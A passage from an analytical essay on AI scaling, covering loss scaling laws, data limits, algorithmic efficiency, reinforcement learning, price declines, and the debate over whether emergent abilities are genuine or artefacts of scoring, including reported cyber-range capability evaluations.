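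The arithmetic and the warning about logarithmic axes are both right, but how bad the returns look also depends on the vertical scale. Loss is itself logarithmic, since it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. A loss of 6 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.25%, and a loss of 3 to one of 5%. The same million-fold increase in compute therefore halved the loss and multiplied the typical probability by 20. Returns diminish steeply on both scales, but there is no special reason to treat either as the measure of capability.

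Ord adds that the Chinchilla curve bends away from a straight line on double-logarithmic axes, and takes this as a sign of even worse scaling. The constant E produces such a bend because the loss can't fall below it. In the corrected fit E is 1.82, so no amount of compute could halve a loss of 2.31. If E reflects how unpredictable text is, a model's inability to reduce it isn't a flaw in the model.

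A more important reply is that small gains in accuracy can let a model complete much longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) considers a task with many steps, each of which the model gets right with the same probability. At 99% per step, the model has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. Raising the accuracy to 99.9% increases that length to 693 steps. However, the paper also finds that real models don't keep a constant accuracy over long tasks.

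Ord accepts that real-world benefits may grow much faster than the technical measures. Ben West raised this point in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), citing an OpenAI chart on which compute and revenue both tripled each year. Ord replied that revenue might be paying for the compute instead of resulting from it. That seems plausible, but the chart is consistent with either explanation.

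The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Ord is neutral in the same exchange about whether the official laws will keep holding (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). He argues that spending can't grow exponentially forever, so each form of scaling will eventually stall, though new forms may take over and produce a series of stacked S-curves. In February 2026 he expected appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards. Limits on spending would cause such a slowdown, and the law relating loss to compute could stay exactly the same.

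### Running out of text

The limited supply of training text seems a more likely source of a threshold. If the amount of text, D, stops growing, enlarging the model can lower the loss no further than E + B/D^β.

Suppose usable text runs out at 10 trillion tokens, the best amount for a budget of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP under the corrected fit. Until then, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 34%. A developer who can afterwards only enlarge the model gets cuts of 28%, 18% and 10% from the next three tenfold increases. The law therefore implies that returns to compute diminish gradually, without even a corner in the loss curve where the text runs out. Just before that point, a little extra compute reduces the loss equally whether it is spent on parameters or text, so losing the option to add text makes almost no difference at first.

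The formula is probably too optimistic about the later steps. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five results from their main fit, all from models with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Those models had losses up to 70% higher than models with similar compute. In the example, the model would have 1.7 tokens per parameter after the first tenfold increase and 0.17 after the second, which is well inside the range where the formula fails.

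Developers can also train on the same text several times, but a model learns less from each further pass. Suppose, for illustration, that each pass adds 90% as much as the one before. Two passes then add 1.9 times as much as one, five add 4.1 times and twenty add 8.8 times. The total can never exceed ten times, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Repetition can work less well than this in practice, because a model may start memorising its training text, but again the benefit fades gradually and doesn't vanish at any particular pass.

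New text will run out between 2028 and 2031, according to a rough guess made in passing in a forum post introducing Beren's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. If compute grows fourfold a year, the best amount of text to train on roughly doubles each year, so even a tenfold error in the estimated supply would move the date by only 3.4 years.

Better selection also makes a given amount of text more useful for training. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared improvements in models since GPT-2 with improvements in datasets. In 2019 a typical open dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 open datasets drew on the whole internet, and their makers trained classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model. Patel and Han's results suggest that better datasets contributed more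 than better models, though they call it naive to conclude that most progress from 2019 to 2024 was just better data engineering.

### Algorithms whose gains grow with scale

Researchers measure an algorithmic improvement by the compute it saves. If a new method needs only C/f compute to match what the old one achieves with C, its compute-equivalent gain is f. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the part of growth that extra inputs don't explain. If f is the same at every scale, the improvement shifts the scaling curve sideways on a logarithmic compute axis without changing its shape.

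Gundlach and colleagues tested whether f is constant. An earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach's team started with a small Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and undid later improvements one at a time. Most of them had saved less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for the Transformer, gave a predicted saving of 21.7-fold over an older design called the LSTM, but the actual saving was 7.9-fold.

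They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the curves to the compute typical of notable models in 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times. The improvements within the Transformer family, by contrast, hardly changed the exponent.

A second gain that depends on scale came from Chinchilla's mix of parameters and training text. Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, more of any extra compute went into parameters. The two recipes are about equally efficient in the range OpenAI tested, but Chinchilla's has a growing advantage in larger models. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, Gundlach and colleagues account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold, with these two changes making up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The move to Transformers looks like an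 important exception to Ord's argument that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for progress by a constant factor without changing how it scales.

If f depends on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the point of comparison. One example is a series of ever larger Transformers that all use "mixture of experts", a method that activates only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, even without new inventions. They are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero.

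These results come from models with at most 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure is sensitive to small errors in the exponents. The LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change estimates of software progress nearly tenfold.

When two methods have different exponents, their lines on a log-log plot must cross somewhere, so one method could be worse in small models and better only past a certain size. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility but found no example. Their two measured gaps suggest that the lines for the LSTM and the Transformer would cross at a reducible loss of about 5.5. A model with that loss would typically give the right token a probability of 0.06%, so the Transformer was ahead even at sizes far too small for either design to be useful.

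At a crossover, the curve showing the lower of the two methods' losses has a true corner, but neither method behaves differently there, and the corner may be slight. If the old method's reducible loss falls 15% with every tenfold increase in compute and the new one's falls 19%, few people looking at the combined curve would notice the bend. The larger danger is that a laboratory that tests ideas on small models will reject a method that would have done better at full size.

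*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. As long as T is below A, better algorithms don't increase capability, which would matter a great deal if AI began inventing them. The abrupt change at T = A comes from the minimum function, which the paper uses for simplicity. The paper also suggests another explanation for the history, that researchers developed algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up.

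### Elbows and broken power laws

Some scaling data bend on a double-logarithmic plot, with one exponent at small scale and another at large scale. A common formula for such a broken power law is

y = a × x^(−b) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−cf).

Here f is the width of the bend, not a compute-equivalent gain. Well below d the slope is −b, and well above it the slope is −(b + c). On double-logarithmic axes, the bend has exactly the shape of the toy phase transition described earlier, with 1/f in place of the number of parts. The slope goes from 10% to 90% of its total change while x grows by a factor of 81^f, which is 81 for f = 1 and about 1.6 for f = 0.1. The bend becomes a sharp corner only as f approaches zero, so a good fit to this formula is not by itself evidence of a phase transition.

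A bend can also appear without any change of exponent. If D is fixed, the loss is a falling power of N plus a constant, and the plotted slope goes from −α toward zero as N grows. With α = 0.348, the slope falls from 90% to 10% of its full value over a 300,000-fold increase in N, which would look like an elbow on a plot that spans fifteen orders of magnitude.

Adding falling power laws together can only make the slope flatter as scale grows, because the slowest term eventually dominates. An elbow where progress speeds up must therefore have another explanation, such as a new method or a wrong value of E. The line steepens if the E subtracted is too large and flattens if it is too small. For example, if the corrected law is true but a researcher subtracts the 2022 value of E, reducible loss appears to fall by 27% per tenfold increase in compute at the top of the table above and by 18% at the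 bottom, when the true figure is 34% throughout.

Shu and colleagues propose a critical point in the network's design. They look at the largest factor by which a layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. If every layer multiplies differences by k, then n layers multiply them by k^n. They argue that "emergent intelligence" occurs only when this factor is 1, and that designs like GPT-2 meet the conditions while those like GPT-1 don't. By emergence they mean that performance approaches a limit as model, text and training all grow without bound. The theory could help explain which designs can scale, but it predicts power laws for model size and data, and doesn't give a size at which an ability should appear.

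### Reinforcement learning and time to think

Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have relied on two further kinds of scaling. One is more reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to good answers. The other is letting the finished model reason for longer before it answers.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning (RL) needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from using 100 times more compute when answering. The estimate rests largely on OpenAI's charts for AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians. A hundredfold increase in answering compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, whereas a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

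Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there are few data points, that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis, and that the slope depends on the algorithm. In one comparison of RL methods at much smaller scale, the better method's slope was more than twice the other's. The factor of 10,000 therefore describes early systems, and later ones may well have improved on it.

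Lines like these can't go on for long. At 30 points per tenfold increase, the line for answering compute would reach 100% at less than five times the largest amount on the chart, and 0% at about a fifth of the smallest. Accuracy has to level off at both ends, which produces an S-curve on a logarithmic axis.

The share of compute that goes to RL creates another apparent threshold. When RL takes up 1% of a training budget, a developer can multiply it by ten and increase the total by only 9%. At 10%, the same step nearly doubles the total, and at 50% it makes the total 5.5 times as large. In February 2026 Ord estimated that RL compute could grow about tenfold before it matched the rest of training, and perhaps another tenfold after that. Growth would then slow because RL had become a noticeable expense, even if it worked as well as before.

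Epoch AI agrees with Ord that RL lets models do tasks they could not do before, however long they had to answer. Of all the evidence, this looks most like a real threshold, though Ord attributes it to training that teaches models to use longer reasoning productively, a skill that can improve by degrees. A short test can also miss rare successes.

### The falling price of a fixed score

The cost of a given level of performance has fallen quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

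By September the estimate had risen. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks fell by a factor of 13 a year. In January 2025, o3 could score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for about 0.04 cents a question.

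Only part of this fall in price comes from algorithmic progress. Chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI (2026), which leaves a factor of almost nine to be explained by better models, more efficient ways of running them and changes in profit margins. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that investors are subsidising the prices. Although answers have become cheaper, *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen because newer models used more computation.

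The decline also slows with time, from 75-fold a year when a score is first reached to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. Forecasts depend heavily on which rate is used. The thousandfold price gap between o3's most expensive puzzle answers and a $3 human worker would close in 2.7 years at 13-fold a year, but in 4.5 years at 4.7-fold.

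## Do scoring and plotting create the sudden jumps?

As language models grow, their average loss falls smoothly, but on some tests their scores stay no better than guessing across several sizes, then rise sharply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of these abilities and concludes that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

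Arithmetic is the best-known example. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. The scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped at 68 billion parameters and 10^23 FLOP. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, only the largest of DeepMind's Gopher models, with 280 billion parameters, did better than chance, scoring more than 20% above it.

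In a test called Word in Context, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the major design changes they had suggested, using 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute.

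The model size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while a LaMDA model with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason. Training models to follow instructions at first helped only those with at least 68 billion parameters, but another team soon made it work for a model with 11 billion.

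### The mirage argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the models had been improving steadily but the scoring had hidden it. An exact-match score gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. A multiple-choice score gives none unless the model rates the right option most likely. If a question has two options, raising the probability of the right one from 49% to 51% changes the score from zero to full credit.

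Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Exact-match scores on answers of four or five digits jumped suddenly as the models grew. They then scored the same answers by counting how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each one. This token edit distance fell smoothly with model size. For example, if the chance of getting each of five digits right rises from 50% to 90%, the average number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 0.5, but the exact-match score rises from 3% to 59%.

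When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact match. The earlier tests had too few questions to detect its rare successes. This is good evidence against a jump in these two tasks, but it comes from only four models. The largest is 26 times the size of the second largest, so there could still be a real jump between them.

For models they could not query, Schaeffer and colleagues analysed the published BIG-Bench results. Their "emergence score" divides the range of a model family's results by the typical step from one model size to the next. Results of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 50 score 50, while five evenly spaced results from 0 to 50 score 4. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent abilities included only 4 metrics, and two of them, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for over 92% of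 the cases.

The 92% would be more informative if compared with the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those two metrics, since the most jumps will appear under common metrics whatever causes them. Schaeffer and colleagues avoided this problem with a more direct test. They took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's performance seemed to jump and re-scored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score measures the squared gap between the probabilities a model gave and the actual outcome.

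Chance could also produce some apparent jumps, because BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, metric and model family. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. Multiplying these figures gives about 88,000 combinations, which is a large number but far fewer than the paper's estimate of around a million.

Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in vision models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. They trained small networks to compress images and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly with network size. When they instead counted the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got a similar result with networks that recognise handwritten digits by giving credit only for sets of up to ten digits with no mistakes. If a network recognises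 each digit with probability p, it gets all ten right with probability p^10:

| Chance of getting each one right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The vision experiments show that scoring can create an apparent jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues write that language models may still have emergent abilities and that the ones reported so far "might likely be a mirage". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, agrees that metrics explain some of the reported cases but not all, and cites sharp transitions under continuous scores.

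### How steep can the formula get?

Schaeffer and colleagues explain the jumps with a simple model of an answer that is L tokens long. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. The loss on a token is −log p, so p = e^(−loss). Now suppose that this loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, c × N^(−a). The exact-match score is then

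accuracy = e^(−L × c × N^(−a)).

Accuracy follows an S-curve when plotted on a logarithmic size axis. It reaches 10% when the total loss over the answer, L × c × N^(−a), falls to 2.303, and 90% when that loss falls to 0.105. Going from 10% to 90% therefore requires the total loss to fall by a factor of 21.9, which requires N to grow by a factor of 21.9^(1/a).

This result doesn't depend on the length of the answer. A longer answer moves the whole curve to the right without changing its shape, because N has to be L^(1/a) times as large to reach the same accuracy as on a single token. In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, Alpay and Alakkad (2026) derive the same shift for answers with several fields that must all be right.

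Suppose that a is 1.34 and that models with 1 billion and 10 billion parameters get 10% and 90% of five-digit answers right. Models reach the same scores on ten-digit answers at 1.7 billion and 17 billion parameters. The rise from 10% to 90% still takes a tenfold increase in size, but it is more gradual on a linear axis because it spans about 15 billion parameters instead of 9 billion.

This seems to contradict the usual explanation, which is that requiring many correct tokens makes the curve steeper. Alpay and Alakkad also describe long answers as sharpening the jump. Longer answers do steepen the curve when accuracy is plotted against p. Accuracy goes from 10% to 90% as p rises from 0.79 to 0.99 for ten tokens, but from 0.977 to 0.999 for a hundred. However, p rises more and more slowly as it approaches 1, and under a power law the two effects cancel exactly.

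Improvement on long answers can still look more sudden in published graphs. On short answers, even the smallest model tested may already be in the upper part of the curve. A longer answer shifts the curve so that its flat lower part falls within the range of model sizes tested.

The steepness depends entirely on the exponent a:

| Exponent a | Growth in size needed to go from 10% to 90% | Largest possible gain from ten times the size | Growth in size needed to offset a tenfold longer answer |
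|---|---|---|---|
| 0.348 | 7,000-fold | 29 points | 750-fold |
| 0.7 | 82-fold | 54 points | 27-fold |
| 1.34 | 10-fold | 82 points | 5.6-fold |
| 10 | 1.4-fold | 100 points | 1.3-fold |

The top row uses the exponent for parameters in the corrected Chinchilla law. With that exponent, a model that scores 1% would still score less than 3% after doubling in size. GPT-3's jump in arithmetic happened between about 7 and 13 billion parameters, so ordinary scaling of the loss can't explain it, even with exact-match scoring. For most of the rise to happen within a tenfold increase in size, the exponent has to be about 1.34, nearly four times the Chinchilla value. The bottom row uses an exponent of 10, which is 29 times the Chinchilla value. It comes from ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), a set of slides about the paper. The slides use it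 to illustrate a very abrupt rise.

The loss on arithmetic answers could well fall faster than the average loss. Those answers make up very little of the text being averaged, so a model can improve quickly at arithmetic while the average barely moves. But then much of the suddenness is already present in the loss on those tokens before anybody chooses a metric. The mirage account is then incomplete without an explanation of why this loss falls so fast, which the general scaling laws don't predict.

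### What the formula leaves out

When a model samples tokens according to its probabilities, the chance of producing a particular answer is exactly the product of each token's probability given the correct tokens before it. The formula therefore works for a single question without assuming that tokens are independent, as long as L × c × N^(−a) gives the total loss computed from those probabilities.

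Averaging over many questions is a bigger problem. The curves for harder questions lie further to the right, so the average usually rises more gradually than the curve for any single question. A test of mixed difficulty therefore generally needs an exponent even larger than 1.34 to produce the same jump.

The formula also leaves out irreducible loss. That is reasonable for arithmetic, where each sum has one right answer. In a task where some ambiguity always remains, the score has a ceiling. For example, if each token has an irreducible loss of 0.01, a model of any size can produce a specified 100-token answer at most 37% of the time.

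The formula omits an effect that supports the mirage account. Evaluators often make a model write its most probable token every time, without random sampling. The model then gets a token right as soon as that token becomes the most probable, which can make the rise steeper than the formula allows. The score on a single question can jump from 0 to 1, as it does in multiple choice. The average score rises sharply if many questions make this jump at about the same model size, and gradually if they make it at very different sizes. How much the questions in a test vary in difficulty can therefore matter as much as the metric.

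By the relabelling test, raising p to the power L can make a rise look steeper or gentler but cannot create or remove a true jump. If p jumped at some size, the exact-match score and the edit distance would both jump there too. But picking the top answer can create a jump, as can pass/fail marking.

### Is the logarithmic axis to blame?

Another objection is that scaling plots put model size on a logarithmic axis, and that the curves would look smooth on a linear one. Wei replied by replotting the arithmetic results on a linear axis, and the jump between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there. It was harder to read because the axis runs to 175 billion parameters, so all the models up to 7 billion fit into the leftmost 4% and the jump takes up about another 3%.

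Whether Wei's reply works in general depends on the formula for the score. Some curves start flat only on a logarithmic size axis, while others also start flat on a linear one. The table shows where each curve is steepest. N0 and K are positive constants.

| Formula for the score | Steepest point on a linear size axis | Steepest point on a logarithmic size axis |
|---|---|---|
| A multiple of log N | At the start | Same slope throughout |
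| N/(N + N0) | At the start | 50% |
| 1 − e^(−N/N0) | At the start | 63% |
| N²/(N² + N0²) | 25% | 50% |
| e^(−K × N^(−0.348)) | 2% | 37% |
| e^(−K × N^(−1.34)) | 17% | 37% |

The objection is correct for 1 − e^(−N/N0) and for N/(N + N0), which has the same form as the earlier example with compute. These curves look like sudden breakthroughs only on a logarithmic axis. A score that grows with log N never appears to accelerate on either axis.

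The other curves all start flat on a linear axis. The flat part would be almost impossible to see with an exponent of 0.348, because the curve passes its steepest point at a score of 2% and shows diminishing returns after that. It is easy to see with an exponent of 1.34. GPT-3's arithmetic scores must follow a curve of this kind, because they gained more per added parameter between 7 and 13 billion parameters than below 7 billion. Wei is therefore right that the logarithmic axis didn't create this spike. However, N²/(N² + N0²) would also pass Wei's test, and it is smooth everywhere.

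The vertical axis can also hide improvement. Wei reports that the curve keeps its shape when error rate is plotted with both axes logarithmic, but that plot hides gains at low accuracy. When a model's accuracy rises from 0.1% to 1%, its error rate falls only from 99.9% to 99%, which is too small a change to see. On a logarithmic axis for accuracy, the same gain takes up as much space as a rise from 10% to 100%. Wei objects that accuracy is often zero, which has no logarithm. Schaeffer and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the models on enough questions that each got some right, and their curves then rose from the smallest model onwards.

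### When only complete success counts

Wei's more important reply is that people often need exact answers. Somebody who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei argues that giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and wouldn't help measure whether a model can add. Koyejo takes the opposite view in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, which gives the example that 376 is a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34.

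Wei has a point that token edit distance can be arbitrary. If the right answer is 400 and each digit is a token, 399 has three wrong digits and 900 has only one, so 900 gets the better score even though it is off by 500 and 399 is off by only 1. But a partial score can still show that a model is improving, even if it is a poor measure of usefulness.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak illustrates both points with an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle (Barak, *Emergent abilities and grokking*). The athlete's jump height increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Suppose the athlete's jumps have a standard deviation of 3 cm and their average height improves by 1 cm a month. The chance of clearing the hurdle then rises from 2% to 98% in a year. For a more consistent athlete, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the same rise takes four months.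 *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the same mechanism in general terms, as a continuous hidden score with a pass mark.

Nothing special happens to the athlete's legs at one metre, so the sudden rise in the success rate isn't evidence of a change in how the athlete jumps. The rise still matters to anyone who has to get over the hurdle. Barak therefore thinks that changing the metric doesn't show that all emergent abilities are a mirage. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a series of steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. We may also not know how to divide a task into steps until someone has solved it. A related doubt, from the reading group's slides, is that many abilities people care about may not be smooth functions of token probabilities.

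Schaeffer went further in interviews than in the mirage paper. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), he said that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". Such a forecast requires having a good continuous measure before the ability appears and knowing where the pass mark lies. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected in Quanta Magazine that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show a sudden improvement, or when.

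The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures both whether a model finishes a task and how many steps it completes. It tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to take over without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The difference is less dramatic when measured in steps. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished.

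If all the steps are equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure, we can apply the p^L formula to these results. An average of 16 steps then implies a success rate of 95.3% per step, and an average of 22 implies 97.6%. The chance of finishing all 32 steps rises from 22% to 46%. A model with a 22% chance would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time, so the results are roughly compatible with a modest improvement at every step. Later in the spring, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*), which would require 98.4% per step.

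But the steps are probably not equally hard. In July, AISI tested GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that such a stall could mean the model lacked the skill for one particular step or couldn't keep up a long operation. If a single step is the obstacle, the chance of finishing depends mostly on that step, so multiplying 32 equal probabilities is the wrong way to calculate it. Improving at everything else might then help a model very little.

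AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, produced a much more abrupt result. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 out of 12. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what ordinary users can do.

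Three models are too few to establish a threshold, even though the results go from no successes to all successes. The models come from different generations, and nobody tested a series of sizes in between. A perfect record in 12 runs also leaves the true success rate uncertain, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would achieve it about once in twenty tries. AISI did see the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. That could be a change in kind, or earlier models may have done these things too rarely or too badly for anyone to notice.

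For network defenders, the completion rate is probably the more important measure, since an attacker who takes over the whole network can do far more damage than one who gets stuck halfway. But completion rates can't distinguish between models that always fail or between models that always succeed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have perfect records on Zero Energy, but the median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with the older model, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with the newer one.

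## Which jumps remain under continuous scores?

A continuous score gives credit for partial progress, so it should turn a false jump into a gradual rise, but on some tasks a sudden change remains. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They plotted test results against each model's training loss instead of its size.

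On eight of the twelve tests, including reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. These four were MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions; its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval; GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems; and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

Du and colleagues re-scored the two exams using the probability each model gave to the right option, and again using the Brier score. The turning point stayed where it was under both. The Brier score improved a little before that point but never got better than 0.75, which a model can reach without knowing any answers by learning to give each of the four options a probability of 25%.

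This is better evidence than an exact-match curve, but it shows a bend rather than a jump, because scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. Du and colleagues' formula sets performance to zero above that threshold and lets it rise as the loss falls further. If the formula were exactly true, the curve could have a corner that smooth relabelling would not remove. But they tested their three largest training runs only about every 43 billion tokens, which makes it hard to tell a corner from a tight bend. The 2.2 threshold also applies only to their text and tokenizer.

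It is also unclear whether the loss itself matters. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls the evidence correlational. It describes two models that predicted unseen Basque text equally well. The one also trained on English gained eight points on a test between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never showed a similar rise.

### The same model, trained hundreds of times

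Most scaling plots show one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers 250 times at each size on a counting task and 200 times at each size on addition. Runs of the same size on the same task differed only in their seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices.

In the counting task, a model saw two numbers and had to count from one to the other. It practised on sequences of up to 30 numbers and then had to produce 60. In the addition task, it practised on up to 35 digits and was tested on 40. Longer problems show whether a model has learned a general procedure. (To make addition learnable, the models wrote their answers backwards and received hints about which digits belonged together.)

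At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one with high scores on the longer problems and one with low scores. Zhao and colleagues could therefore produce very different scaling curves by picking seeds. With the same data and settings, seed 93 gave a sudden jump on the counting task and seed 205 gave a nearly straight rise.

The clusters did not come from exact-match scoring. Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously if the loss on every token does. The addition runs still formed two clusters. The counting runs did too in some cases, but the failures were more spread out.

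As the models grew, the successful cluster appeared abruptly, rather than through a single cluster spreading out and slowly dividing in two. Addition models with eight attention heads per layer began to produce highly successful runs at three layers, and models with six layers did so at two heads per layer. (An attention head lets a model draw on earlier tokens.) Zhao and colleagues call the size at which these runs begin the minimum capacity for the task. In the counting task, one-layer models were nearly perfect at the lengths they were trained on but failed on the longer sequences at every width.

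Minimum capacity is the best candidate for a genuine threshold in model size in these experiments. But layers and heads come in whole numbers, so nobody can train a model with 2.5 layers to check whether the chance of success jumps or rises steeply. Even 200 failures in 200 runs would be compatible with a success rate of up to 1.5%, so a proof that smaller models cannot carry out the procedure would be more convincing than any number of failed runs. The exact minimum is also slightly uncertain, because the paper's appendix lists 2 layers among the depths with the clearest split.

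### Why single runs jump

Suppose that a failed run scores 0% and a successful one 80%, and that larger models succeed more often:

| Model | Chance of success | Most common score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (smallest) | 10% | 0% | 8% |
| B | 30% | 0% | 24% |
| C | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| E (largest) | 95% | 80% | 76% |

The most common score jumps by 80 points between B and C, while the average never rises by more than 24 points from one model to the next. A developer who trains each model once has a 65% chance of seeing a single jump from failure to success, with no reversals, and that jump could fall between any two neighbouring models. There is a 33% chance that a larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded.

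Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their addition models. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs grew gradually, except from 2 to 3 layers, where the successful cluster appeared. In the counting task, average accuracy fell and then recovered as the models became wider because the chance of success dipped, even though the successful runs kept improving.

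So both sides of the earlier argument are partly right. The difference between a run that has learned to add and one that hasn't is real, and better scoring doesn't remove it. But a jump between a single run of a smaller model and a single run of a larger one is poor evidence that the ability requires the larger model.

Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took pretrained Qwen2.5 language models and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions, with 80 runs per mixture for the 0.5-billion-parameter model. When MMLU made up 5% of the text, most runs scored near 0% because the models didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near 0% and another reached 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher.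 The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that level with only 10% MMLU.

The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on the MMLU answers, where a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the runs formed a single cluster (p < 0.001). The distribution of ordinary training loss across the same kind of runs had one smooth peak. This difference is a further reason to doubt that average loss determines which abilities a model has.

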